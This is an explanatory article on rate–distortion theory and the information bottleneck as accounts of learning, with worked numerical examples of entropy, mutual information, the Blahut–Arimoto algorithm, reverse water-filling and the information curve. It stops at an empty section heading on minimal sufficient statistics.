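# Rate–distortion theory and the information bottleneck as accounts of learning

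## Basic measures of information

Rate–distortion theory and the information bottleneck belong to information theory, the mathematical study of how many bits it takes to store or send a message. Both concern lossy compression, which keeps only part of the original. Rate–distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits needed to describe a signal to within a stated error. The information bottleneck instead gives the shortest description of the signal that still predicts a second variable. A model that learns from examples also has to keep some features of its input and ignore the rest, so researchers have used both theories as accounts of learning.

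A recording of speech takes orders of magnitude more bits than a transcript of the words, according to *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999). If only the words matter, most of the signal can be discarded. But the transcript is nearly useless for identifying the speaker, which depends on qualities of the voice that the transcript leaves out. Since the same recording can serve either purpose, something besides the signal has to specify what is relevant. Tishby and colleagues proposed naming a second variable, here the transcript or the speaker's identity, and counting as relevant whatever in the signal helps to predict it.

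Shannon (1948), in the field's founding paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, took the basic problem to be reproducing a message at a distance, exactly or approximately. He deliberately set aside the message's meaning as irrelevant to the engineering. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, a commentary on the theory, pointed out that a message full of meaning and one of pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. The quantities defined below depend only on probabilities, and relevance comes in through the choice of variables.

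Three letters stand for those variables throughout. X is the input signal, such as the recording. Y is the relevance variable, or target, which is the variable to be predicted, such as the words. T is the compressed representation of X, such as a transcript that a program makes from the recording. The encoder is the rule that turns X into T. It may involve chance, so its general form is a conditional probability p(t|x), the probability of representation t when the input is x.

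### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The entropy of X measures how uncertain its value is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

The sum runs over the possible values of X, and the logarithm is large for improbable ones. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Shannon chose a logarithm partly because it fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, even though the number of possible patterns is squared. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, while natural logarithms, which many machine learning papers use, give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

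Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone observes Y:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ (1/p(x|y))

For example, let Y be the result of tossing the fair coin. Let X equal Y if the biased coin lands heads, and the opposite of Y if it lands tails. X is then a noisy copy of Y that matches it 90% of the time. On its own, X is as unpredictable as a fair coin, so H(X) = 1 bit. Once Y is known, the only remaining uncertainty is how the biased coin landed, so H(X|Y) = 0.469 bits.

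Observing one variable never increases the entropy of another on average, but a particular observation can. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) give an example in their graduate textbook *Information Theory*. If X records whether at least one of two fair coins landed heads, its entropy H(X) is 0.811 bits. Learning that the first coin landed tails raises the uncertainty about X to 1 bit, while learning that it landed heads reduces it to zero. The average is 0.5 bits, which is less than H(X).

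Mutual information is the size of the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

For the noisy copy, the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Two other properties cause problems when researchers try to measure it inside neural networks. Any reversible change to the values of X, such as stretching or scrambling them, leaves I(X;Y) unchanged, even if the new values are much harder to use. And if X is continuous, an exact copy of X has infinite mutual information with it, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits.

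The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. It is not a distance, because it depends on the order of P and Q. It is 0.737 bits with the fair coin as P and the biased coin as Q, and 0.531 bits with the two swapped. Polyanskiy and Wu explain the asymmetry with a more extreme pair, a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. If the coin being tossed always lands heads, a long run of heads makes this more and more plausible but never proves it, and the divergence with that coin as P is 1 bit. If the coin being tossed is fair, a single tail rules out the always-heads coin, and the divergence with the fair coin as P is infinite.

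KL divergence also measures the extra loss from a wrong forecast. If outcomes follow P and a forecaster assigns them probabilities Q, the average of log₂ (1/Q(x)) is H(P) + D(P‖Q). Machine learning researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss. Its minimum is H(P), reached only when Q = P.

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(x,y) and the product p(x)p(y), which would be the joint distribution if X and Y were independent. It also equals the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y)) over the values of X, where each divergence measures how far learning x shifts the odds on Y. In the coin example, each value of X shifts the odds on Y from 50:50 to 90:10, and the divergence between those two distributions is again 0.531 bits.

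### Lossless and lossy compression

Lossless compression shortens a message while still letting a decoder recover it exactly. It gives common outcomes short codewords and rare outcomes long ones. Shannon cited telegraphy, where E, the most common letter in English, gets a single dot, while Q, X and Z get longer sequences.

Entropy is the floor for this kind of compression because short codewords are scarce. Suppose a code gives outcome x a codeword of l(x) bits, and suppose that a decoder can split any run of codewords in only one way (a uniquely decodable code). The lengths must then satisfy the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1. A code that spends a one-bit codeword on some outcome has used up half of that budget, and a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter. So the numbers q(x) = 2^(−l(x)) act as a probability distribution, possibly with a total below 1, and the average codeword length is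 the cost of forecasting with q:

Σ p(x) l(x) = H(X) + D(p‖q) ≥ H(X)

Rounding log₂ (1/p(x)) up to a whole number gives codeword lengths that satisfy the inequality and average less than H(X) + 1 bits. No rounding is needed in an example from Polyanskiy and Wu, where four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits average 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy.

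Because of the rounding, a single toss of the biased coin takes one whole bit, more than twice its entropy of 0.469 bits. Encoding tosses in groups reduces this excess. If the four possible pairs have codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, with the shortest for two heads, the average falls to 0.645 bits per toss. For a block of 1,000 tosses, the best code averages between 469 and 470 bits in total.

A code can average slightly fewer bits than the entropy if it has to describe only one message and doesn't need to mark where the codeword ends. For blocks of 100 symbols from a particular three-letter source, Polyanskiy and Wu calculate that the best such code averages 134.4 bits, while the entropy is 139.0 bits. The saving grows only with the logarithm of the block's length, so the saving per symbol approaches zero as blocks get longer.

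Any further reduction makes the compression lossy, meaning that some of the original cannot be recovered. Continuous signals such as sound can only be compressed this way. A lossy scheme needs a criterion for which losses are acceptable. The rate–distortion function takes this criterion as given and specifies the lowest rate for each level of average error.

The rate of a representation T is the number of bits per input that it keeps about X, measured by the mutual information I(X;T). Tishby and colleagues justify this measure by counting. Over long sequences, a source with entropy H(X) behaves as though it had 2^H(X) equally likely inputs. Each value of T stands for about 2^H(X|T) of them, so the inputs fall into about 2^I(X;T) distinguishable groups, and naming a group takes I(X;T) bits. The entropy H(T) would be the wrong measure because a random encoder can add noise. If T is a fair coin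 toss independent of X, then H(T) is 1 bit but the rate is zero.

### The data processing inequality

The encoder produces T from X alone, so T can depend on Y only through X, and the joint distribution factorises as p(x,y,t) = p(x,y) p(t|x). The three variables therefore form a Markov chain, written Y–X–T or equivalently T–X–Y, which means that Y and T are independent given X. Tishby and colleagues stress that this chain is not an assumption about how the data arose. A statistical model with T as a hidden cause would instead posit the chain X–T–Y, in which T accounts for all of the dependence between X and Y, whereas in Y–X–T it may capture only part of that dependence.

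The data processing inequality follows directly:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T)

Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides from Duke University, glosses the result as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof splits the information that X and T jointly hold about Y in two ways:

I(X,T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T)

Here I(T;Y|X) is the mutual information between T and Y given X, which is zero in a Markov chain. This leaves I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T). The last term cannot be negative, so I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). It is exactly the information about Y lost by replacing X with T. Exchanging the roles of Y and T gives the other bound.

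The noisy copy illustrates both bounds. Suppose T is made from X the same way X was made from Y, with another toss of the biased coin. T then agrees with X 90% of the time but with Y only 82% of the time, so I(X;Y) and I(X;T) are both 0.531 bits, while I(T;Y) is 0.320 bits.

The data processing inequality limits how much information a representation can hold, but not how easy that information is to use. For example, a good transcript contains no more information about the spoken words than the recording does, but a search program can do far more with the transcript.

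### Sufficient statistics

Data can be processed without losing information about Y. A statistic T is any function of the data X, and it is sufficient for Y when it preserves all the information X contains about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). According to the reference page *Sufficient Statistics*, R. A. Fisher introduced the idea in the 1920s and Jerzy Neyman refined it in the 1930s.

Coin flips are the usual example. Let Y be the unknown bias of a coin, X the full sequence of n flips, and T the number of heads. Xie shows that T is sufficient because, given k heads, every possible sequence has the same probability, 1 divided by the number of ways to place k heads among n flips, whatever the bias. Someone who knows only k could generate a sequence with the same distribution by placing k heads at random among the n flips, so the original order adds no information about the bias.

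A sufficient statistic need not compress the data. The full sequence of flips is sufficient, and so is the count together with the result of the first flip. A minimal sufficient statistic, such as the count for coin flips, is one that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. By the data processing inequality, it has the lowest rate I(X;T) of any statistic that keeps all of I(X;Y).

For a numerical example of the saving, suppose someone picks the fair coin or the 90% coin at random and flips it ten times. Let Y be the coin picked.

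| Representation T of the ten flips | Rate I(X;T), bits | Information about the coin I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 8.11 | 0.76 |
| Number of heads and result of first flip | 3.69 | 0.76 |
| Number of heads | 3.04 | 0.76 |
| Whether there were eight or more heads | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The count removes about five of the eight bits without losing any information about the coin. The yes-or-no summary in the last row is not sufficient, but it cuts the rate by a further two thirds and loses only 0.10 bits about the coin. Whether this tradeoff is good depends on the value of a bit about Y relative to a bit of rate, and the information bottleneck makes this relative value an explicit part of the problem.

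## Rate–distortion theory: the fewest bits for a given error

In rate–distortion theory, the criterion for acceptable losses is a distortion measure, a function d(x,t) that gives the penalty for representing input x by t. For bits or letters, the usual choice is Hamming distortion, which is 0 when t equals x and 1 otherwise, so its average is the fraction of symbols that are wrong. For numbers, the usual choice is squared error, (x − t)². Shannon argued that any reasonable criterion of quality for long messages amounts to averaging some function of this kind. The function need not be a true distance, since mistaking a for b may be worse than mistaking b for a.

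The rate–distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which the average distortion stays within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;T), over all encoders p(t|x) with Σ p(x) p(t|x) d(x,t) ≤ D

On its own, D is the distortion allowed. With two distributions in brackets, as in D(P‖Q), it is still the KL divergence.

A looser limit admits more encoders, so R(D) never rises as D grows. It is also convex, so each further unit of allowed error saves no more bits than the one before. This is because averaging the probabilities of two encoders on the curve gives an encoder whose distortion is the average of the two distortions and whose mutual information is at most the average of the two rates.

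### Shannon's theorem

So far R(D) is only the solution to a minimisation problem about a single input. Shannon's theorem connects it to the number of bits a real code uses. Suppose a source produces blocks of n independent inputs drawn from the same distribution p(x). A code assigns each block one of 2^(nR) index numbers, which takes R bits per input. The decoder looks up the number in a codebook that lists one reproduced block for each number.

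If R is greater than R(D), long enough blocks allow codes whose average distortion is as close to D as desired. If R is less than R(D), no code achieves D at any block length. Shannon stated the result in 1948. Cover and Thomas (1991), in their textbook chapter *Rate Distortion Theory*, credit his 1959 paper with the first proof. Their own proof assumes a finite set of inputs and a bounded distortion measure, though the result also holds for well-behaved continuous sources. They define the distortion of a block as the average over its positions, so the theory does not directly cover a limit on the worst error in a block.

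A chain of inequalities proves the impossibility half of the theorem. A number with 2^(nR) possible values carries at most nR bits about the block. Because the inputs are independent, nR is also at least the sum of the information each reproduced symbol carries about its own input. Each term is at least R(Dᵢ), where Dᵢ is the average distortion at position i. Because the rate–distortion function is convex, the average of these terms is at least R(D), so R cannot be smaller than R(D).

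To prove the other half, Shannon filled the codebook at random. He drew 2^(nR) blocks, independently of the source, from p(t), the output distribution of the encoder that attains the minimum. A codeword fits a source block if the pair looks like an input and output of that optimal encoder, which happens with probability of about 2^(−nI(X;T)). If R is even slightly larger than I(X;T), the expected number of fitting codewords grows exponentially with n, and the chance of finding none goes to zero. The encoder then sends the index of any codeword that fits.

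This is why mutual information gives the right number of bits. It is the logarithm of the number of random codewords needed to find one that fits, divided by the number of inputs. This result agrees with the earlier count of distinguishable groups of inputs.

The optimal p(t|x) is usually random, yet the code just described is deterministic once the codebook is fixed. Shannon remarked that the noise in the recovered message comes from a kind of quantising at the transmitter. A codeword differs from its source block at some positions, and over a long block these differences have the same statistics as random errors drawn from p(t|x).

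The proof shows that good codes exist but doesn't provide a practical one. To encode 1,000 fair bits at 0.531 bits each, the random codebook would need about 2^531 entries.

### A fair bit with 10% errors

The rate–distortion function of a fair bit is 0.531 bits when 10% of the reproduced bits may be wrong. Let E equal 1 when T differs from X and 0 otherwise. Given T, knowing X is equivalent to knowing E, so H(X|T) = H(E|T) ≤ H(E). Since E equals 1 with a probability of at most 10%, H(E) is at most 0.469 bits. The rate, H(X) − H(X|T), is therefore at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. An encoder that produces the noisy copy from the previous section, by flipping each bit with a probability of 10%, attains this bound.

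A simpler scheme would store 80% of the bits and guess the rest. Half of the guesses would be wrong, which also gives 10% errors, but the rate would be 0.8 bits.

If X equals 1 with probability q, the same argument gives

R(D) = H₂(q) − H₂(D), for D up to the smaller of q and 1 − q

where H₂(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Beyond that point the rate is zero, because the decoder can always output the more common value.

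Codes for short blocks do much worse than the limit. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of compressing two fair bits to one. Keeping the first bit and guessing the second gives 25% errors at 0.5 bits per input. No other code for pairs does better, because two codewords can exactly match only two of the four possible pairs, and each of the others then has at least one wrong bit. With long blocks, 25% errors would require only 0.189 bits per input, and 0.5 bits per input would reduce the errors to 11%.

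How quickly the gap closes depends on how much blocks vary in difficulty. If 30% of inputs are ones, some blocks contain more ones than usual and need more bits, so the code needs spare capacity. The gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For an error rate of 10%, and a 10% chance that a block exceeds it, the leading terms of Krishnamachari's formula give 0.484 bits per input at n = 100 and 0.435 at n = 1,000, compared with a limit of 0.412. Blocks of fair bits are all equally hard to compress, so the gap shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

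I(X;T) is the number of bits per input that joint coding of many inputs could approach. A neural network usually encodes its inputs one at a time, so storing a single value of T may take more bits.

### The form of the optimal encoder

Finding R(D) means minimising one quantity while holding another below a limit. The standard method is to combine them into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

I(X;T) + β × (average of d(X,T))

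The multiplier β is the price of a unit of distortion, and a larger β gives a more detailed representation. The encoder's probabilities must also sum to 1 for each x, which adds a second multiplier λ(x). Measuring information in nats and setting the derivative with respect to p(t|x) to zero gives

p(x) [ln (p(t|x)/p(t)) + βd(x,t) + λ(x)/p(x)] = 0

The last term does not depend on t, so it only sets a normalising constant Z(x). The solution is

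p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−βd(x,t)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ p(t) exp(−βd(x,t))

The encoder starts from the overall frequency of each representative t and reduces the probability of those that represent the input x badly. At β = 0, the probabilities do not depend on x. As β grows, they concentrate on the representatives with the lowest distortion for x.

At the optimum, small changes to the encoder leave the objective unchanged to first order. Any change in rate must therefore offset β times the change in distortion, so the slope of R(D) is −β. For the fair bit with 10% errors, exp(β) equals the odds of a correct bit, 9 to 1, so β is 2.20 nats, or 3.17 bits, per unit of distortion. Raising the error rate from 10% to 11% would save about 0.03 bits per input, while raising it from 40% to 41% would save less than 0.006.

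The formula does not give the encoder directly, because p(t) on the right-hand side depends on the encoder. Shannon derived an equivalent exponential form in 1948 but found such solutions so hard to evaluate that they "seem to be of little value". In 1972, Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published an algorithm that made them usable.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm takes p(x), the distortion measure, a fixed list of representatives and a value of β, and proceeds as follows:

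1. Guess p(t), giving every representative some probability. Equal probabilities will do.
2. Compute the encoder p(t|x) from the exponential formula.
3. Compute the distribution of representatives that this encoder produces, p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing.

The final rate and distortion are one point on the R(D) curve, and repeating the process with other values of β traces out the rest.

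For the source with 30% ones, again with exp(β) = 9, starting from equal probabilities gives a first encoder that flips zeros and ones alike 10% of the time. It produces ones 34% of the time, and using that as the new p(t) gives an encoder that produces them 28.5% of the time. The next two passes give 26.4% and 25.6%, approaching a limit of 25%. The final encoder turns 25% of ones into zeros but only 3.6% of zeros into ones. Its overall error rate is still 10%, but its rate is 0.412 bits instead of 0.456 because it makes most of its errors on the rarer symbol.

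To see why the process reaches the best solution, replace p(t) in the mutual information with an arbitrary distribution r(t):

Σ p(x) D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) = I(X;T) + D(p(t)‖r(t))

The last term is never negative and vanishes when r(t) = p(t), so step 3 chooses the best r for the current encoder. Step 2 chooses the best encoder for the current r, so neither step can increase the objective. The objective is convex in the encoder and r taken together, so every local minimum is global and the iterations cannot get stuck at a poor one, as alternating methods can in many other problems. Blahut (1972), in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, introduced this view of R(D) as a double minimum. Csiszar (1974), in *On the computation of rate-distortion functions*, proved that the iterations converge to a point on the curve whenever the list of representatives is finite.

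The original Blahut–Arimoto algorithm keeps β fixed during a run, so a user who wants a particular D has to search for the β that gives it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Variations on a Theme by Blahut and Arimoto*, adjust β at every iteration by solving an equation in one unknown.

Several encoders may attain the minimum value, so reaching it does not always determine the encoder. Huffmann and Boche (2025), in *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions*, proved that although R(D) is usually computable, no general algorithm computes an optimal encoder, even for simple distortion measures. This rules out a universal test for when the encoder is close enough to optimal. The algorithm can still work on well-behaved problems such as the binary source, for which Krishnamachari reports convergence to machine precision in 20 to 50 iterations.

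The guarantee of a global optimum also depends on keeping the list of representatives fixed. Tishby and colleagues point out that choosing the representatives and assigning inputs to them at the same time generally leads to a problem without a unique solution. The Lloyd algorithm, a common way to design quantisers, does both by repeatedly assigning each input to the nearest representative and then moving each representative to the average of its inputs. Cover and Thomas note that it converges only to a local minimum.

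### A Gaussian source

For a Gaussian source with variance σ² and squared error as the distortion measure, the rate–distortion function is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), for D up to σ²

and zero beyond that. Solving for D gives D = σ² × 2^(−2R), so each bit divides the squared error by four. One bit per input leaves an error of σ²/4, and two bits leave σ²/16.

The proof resembles the one for the fair bit. It uses differential entropy h, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables, which can be negative but still satisfies I(X;T) = h(X) − h(X|T). Given T, the uncertainty about X is the uncertainty about the error X − T. Among errors with a mean square of at most D, a Gaussian one with variance D has the highest differential entropy, ½ log₂(2πeD). Subtracting this from h(X) = ½ log₂(2πeσ²) gives the formula as a lower bound. Equality holds when X equals T plus independent Gaussian noise of variance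 D. T then has variance σ² − D, so the best representation varies less than the signal. At one bit per input, its variance is three quarters of the signal's.

Coding the inputs one at a time does worse here too. The best one-bit code for a single Gaussian input records only its sign, and the decoder outputs +0.80σ or −0.80σ. Cover and Thomas give the resulting error as 0.363σ², compared with 0.25σ² for long blocks. Coding the inputs together helps even though they are independent, and Cover and Thomas explain why geometrically. A block of n inputs is a point in n-dimensional space, and the codewords have to cover the likely points with spheres of radius √(nD). Coding each input separately places the codewords on a rectangular grid, which covers the space inefficiently.

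Among sources with a given variance, a Gaussian requires the highest rate for a given squared error, so the Gaussian formula, ½ log₂(σ²/D), is an upper bound on the rate for all of them.

### Several components and reverse water-filling

Real signals have many components, and an encoder has to divide its bits among them. Suppose the components are independent Gaussians with variances σᵢ², and the distortion is the total squared error. One more bit spent on a component removes three quarters of that component's remaining error, so the bits should go wherever the remaining error is largest. This continues until every component that receives any bits has the same error, θ. A component whose variance is already below θ gets no bits, and the decoder simply outputs its mean. The errors and the total rate are

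Dᵢ = min(θ, σᵢ²), R(D) = Σ ½ log₂(σᵢ²/Dᵢ)

where θ is chosen so that the errors sum to D. This allocation is called reverse water-filling, with θ as the water level. Components with variances of 16, 4 and 1 show the effect of raising it:

| Water level θ | Bits for variance 16 | Bits for variance 4 | Bits for variance 1 | Total bits | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
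| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

As the number of available bits falls, an optimal encoder under squared error drops the component with the lowest variance first. If the components are correlated, the same rule applies to the principal components, the uncorrelated directions whose variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

### What the theory takes as given

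Everything above assumes that the source distribution p(x) and the distortion measure d are known. A learner has only a sample from p(x) and has to estimate the distribution from it. More data about X would not determine d, which has to come from elsewhere.

Squared error is often a poor measure of distortion. Cover and Thomas give the example of a speech waveform shifted slightly in time, which sounds almost the same but has a large squared error. Shannon suggested measuring the distortion of speech by the fraction of words that a listener misinterprets, and thought that enough experiments could in principle determine such a function. Tishby and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to write down the correct function, because the relevant features of speech depend on the auditory system and on the sounds a person heard early in life. They also observed that an arbitrary choice of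 the distortion function d amounts to an arbitrary choice of features.

The three-component example shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose the target Y depends only on the component with variance 1. At three bits, the encoder that minimises squared error allocates no bits to that component, so its representation contains no information about Y. Allocating all three bits to that component would reduce its error to 1/64 of its variance. Some later methods are designed to work without a known distortion measure, while the information bottleneck derives one from Y.

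## The information bottleneck: a second variable defines what matters

Choosing a distortion function arbitrarily means choosing features arbitrarily, so the information bottleneck scores a representation by how much information it carries about the relevance variable Y. Tishby and colleagues suggest several choices of Y besides transcripts and speakers' identities. For text, Y might be parts of speech for grammar checking or dictionary senses for document retrieval. For protein sequences, it might be the folded structure. In such cases people can collect pairs of X and Y even though nobody can write down the right distortion function.

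The problem is to find the encoder with the lowest rate that still keeps a required amount of information, α, about Y:

minimise I(X;T) over all encoders p(t|x) with I(T;Y) ≥ α

As in rate–distortion theory, a multiplier turns the constraint into a price, which gives the objective

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

Both terms are in bits, so β has no units. An extra bit of rate improves the objective only if it adds more than 1/β bits of information about Y. Some papers put β on the compression term instead. For example, Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020) maximise I(T;Y) − βI(X;T) in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, so their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.

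The optimisation is older than the name. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who used a version of it to simplify a proof about the information two variables have in common.

### Deriving the optimal encoder

The encoder p(t|x) is the only thing to choose. Together with p(x,y), it determines how often each representation occurs and what each one implies about Y:

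p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)

The formula for p(y|t) relies on the Markov chain Y–X–T.

The derivation, in nats, follows the one for the rate–distortion encoder. Changing p(t|x) also changes p(t) and p(y|t), but these indirect effects cancel. The derivative of I(X;T) with respect to p(t|x) is p(x) ln (p(t|x)/p(t)), and the derivative of I(T;Y) is p(x) Σ p(y|x) ln (p(y|t)/p(y)), summed over y. With a multiplier λ(x) to make the encoder's probabilities sum to 1, the condition for a minimum is

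p(x) [ln (p(t|x)/p(t)) − β Σ p(y|x) ln (p(y|t)/p(y)) + λ(x)/p(x)] = 0

The KL divergence appears when the sum over y is split into two parts:

Σ p(y|x) ln (p(y|t)/p(y)) = D(p(y|x)‖p(y)) − D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))

The divergence from p(y) does not depend on t, so it only affects the normalising constant Z(x). Solving for the encoder gives

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x)

This is the rate–distortion encoder with d(x,t) = D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)). Tishby and colleagues call this divergence the "effective distortion measure" and stress that they never assumed it. Each representation t gives a forecast of Y, and the distortion is the extra loss from using that forecast instead of the better one based on x. Inputs that imply the same forecast are therefore interchangeable, even if they look very different.

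Averaging this distortion over inputs and representations gives

average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y)

The average distortion equals the information about Y that the encoder loses. Since I(X;Y) is fixed, minimising I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) is the same as minimising I(X;T) plus β times the average distortion.

In rate–distortion theory, the distortion d(x,t) is fixed before the optimisation begins, but here it depends on p(y|t), which depends on the encoder. The equations for p(t|x), p(t) and p(y|t) must therefore all hold at once, which is why Tishby and colleagues call them self-consistent. Solving them determines both the representatives and the assignment of inputs to them.

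Satisfying the equations does not guarantee a minimum. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that an encoder that ignores its input satisfies them at every β. Finding the best solution takes an algorithm, except in special cases such as Gaussian variables.

### An example with four symbols

Let X be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and let Y be either 0 or 1, with probability 0.9 of being 1 when X is odd and 0.1 when X is even. Y is 1 half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once X is known, Y is as uncertain as the biased coin from the first section, so H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits and I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits.

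A code that may use only one bit per symbol has to sort the four symbols into two groups. There are three ways to do this with groups of equal size:

| Groups | Mean squared error | Average KL distortion, bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 0.25 | 0.531 | 0 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 1.00 | 0 | 0.531 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 1.25 | 0.531 | 0 |

Grouping the symbols as {1,2} and {3,4}, with 1.5 and 3.5 as the representatives, minimises squared error. Splitting off a single symbol would raise the error to 0.5. But each group contains one symbol that makes Y = 1 likely and one that makes it unlikely. Learning the group leaves the odds on Y at 50:50, so the code keeps no information about Y.

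The bottleneck solution groups {1,3} and {2,4}. The symbols in each group give the same forecast of Y, so merging them keeps all 0.531 bits of information about Y. The squared error is four times as large, but this doesn't affect the forecast. The numerals are only names, so if 2 and 3 were swapped, the right grouping would happen to minimise squared error, while the bottleneck solution would still group the same underlying symbols.

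*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) generalizes this example to an input with one bit related to Y and any number of irrelevant bits. In the example here, the relevant bit is whether X is odd or even, and the single irrelevant bit is whether X is in the lower or upper half of the range. The squared-error code uses its one bit to record which half X is in. A two-bit code that copies X exactly records both bits, but still provides only 0.531 bits of information about Y.

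At a finite β, the optimal encoder is partly random. At β = 2, it puts each symbol in the wrong group with a probability of 5.4%. The probability of Y = 1 is then 0.857 given one representation and 0.143 given the other. Given symbol 1, it is 0.9, which diverges from these two predictions by 0.008 and 1.439 nats. The difference is 1.431, and exp(2 × 1.431) gives odds of about 17.5 to 1 in favour of the right group. These odds match the 5.4% error rate, so the solution is self-consistent.

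This noise lowers the rate from 1 bit to 0.696 bits and the information about Y from 0.531 to 0.407 bits. The objective I(X;T) − 2I(T;Y) improves from −0.062 to −0.118, so with this weight on I(T;Y), the random encoder does better than the noiseless grouping.

### The information curve

The information curve gives the highest I(T;Y) attainable at each value of I(X;T). Its axes span the information plane, in which every encoder is a point on or below the curve. The four-symbol example has an exact formula. Zaidi and colleagues state that when X and Y are fair bits that disagree with probability p, the best T is a copy of X with some probability q of being flipped. Applied to the odd-or-even bit, with p = 0.1, this gives

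I(X;T) = 1 − H₂(q), I(T;Y) = 1 − H₂(0.1 + 0.8q)

where H₂ is the entropy of a biased coin, as before. Each value of q corresponds to a value of β:

| β | Chance of the wrong group, q | Rate I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 or less | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.64 at the origin |
| 1.62 | 25% | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0.62 |
| 1.81 | 10% | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.55 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 0.696 | 0.407 | 0.50 |
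| 2.72 | 1% | 0.919 | 0.506 | 0.37 |
| Approaching infinity | 0% | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |

The curve is concave, so each extra bit of rate adds at most as much information about Y as the one before. This follows much as the convexity of R(D) does. Given any two encoders, a third can pick one of them at random for each input and record its pick in T. Its rate and its information about Y are then weighted averages of theirs, so the curve cannot fall below the straight line between two attainable points.

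The slope of the curve is 1/β, by the same argument that gave R(D) a slope of −β. In papers that multiply the compression term by β, including *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019), the slope is β.

By the data processing inequality, I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;T), so the curve starts at the origin and stays on or below the diagonal. Its slope at the origin is therefore at most 1, and because the curve is concave, its slope is at most 1 everywhere. The 1999 paper wrongly describes the curves as leaving the origin "with infinite slope". For small β the optimum stays at the origin, so no part of the curve has the infinite slope that 1/β gives as β approaches 0.

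Park, Fahs and Assaad (2026), in *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*, prove this in one line for any β between 0 and 1:

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(X;T) ≥ 0

An encoder that ignores its input gives an objective of zero, and no other encoder does better until β exceeds a critical value, usually well above 1. This value is the reciprocal of the curve's slope at the origin, which is 1/0.64 = 1.5625 in the example and 1/ρ² for a pair of Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) likewise finds that the Gaussian curve is steepest at the origin and has a slope below 1 throughout.

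Wu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the critical β from any subset A of the inputs:

critical β ≤ (1/P(A) − 1) / (Σ p(y|A)²/p(y) − 1)

The bound is low when A is common and implies a confident forecast that differs from the overall frequencies of Y. In the example, {1,3} gives 1/0.64, which is the exact threshold. Symbol 1 alone gives 3/0.64, or 4.69, because it is rarer. The group {1,2} gives no finite bound because it carries no information about Y.

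The threshold matters in practice because setting β below it prevents learning. Wu and colleagues trained neural networks with an approximate bottleneck objective to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, after flipping 20% of the training labels. Accuracy stayed at chance below β = 3.25 and rose sharply above it. If the digits were equally common and perfectly distinguishable, the exact threshold would be 1/0.36, or 2.78, so the networks needed a somewhat larger β than the theory requires. With heavier label noise, the threshold in their experiments could be as high as about 500.

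At the other end, the curve becomes flat once T holds all of I(X;Y), which happens at 1 bit in the example. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that if Y is an exact function of X, the curve follows the diagonal until it reaches H(Y), and varying β no longer traces out the curve.

### Relaxing the minimal sufficient statistic

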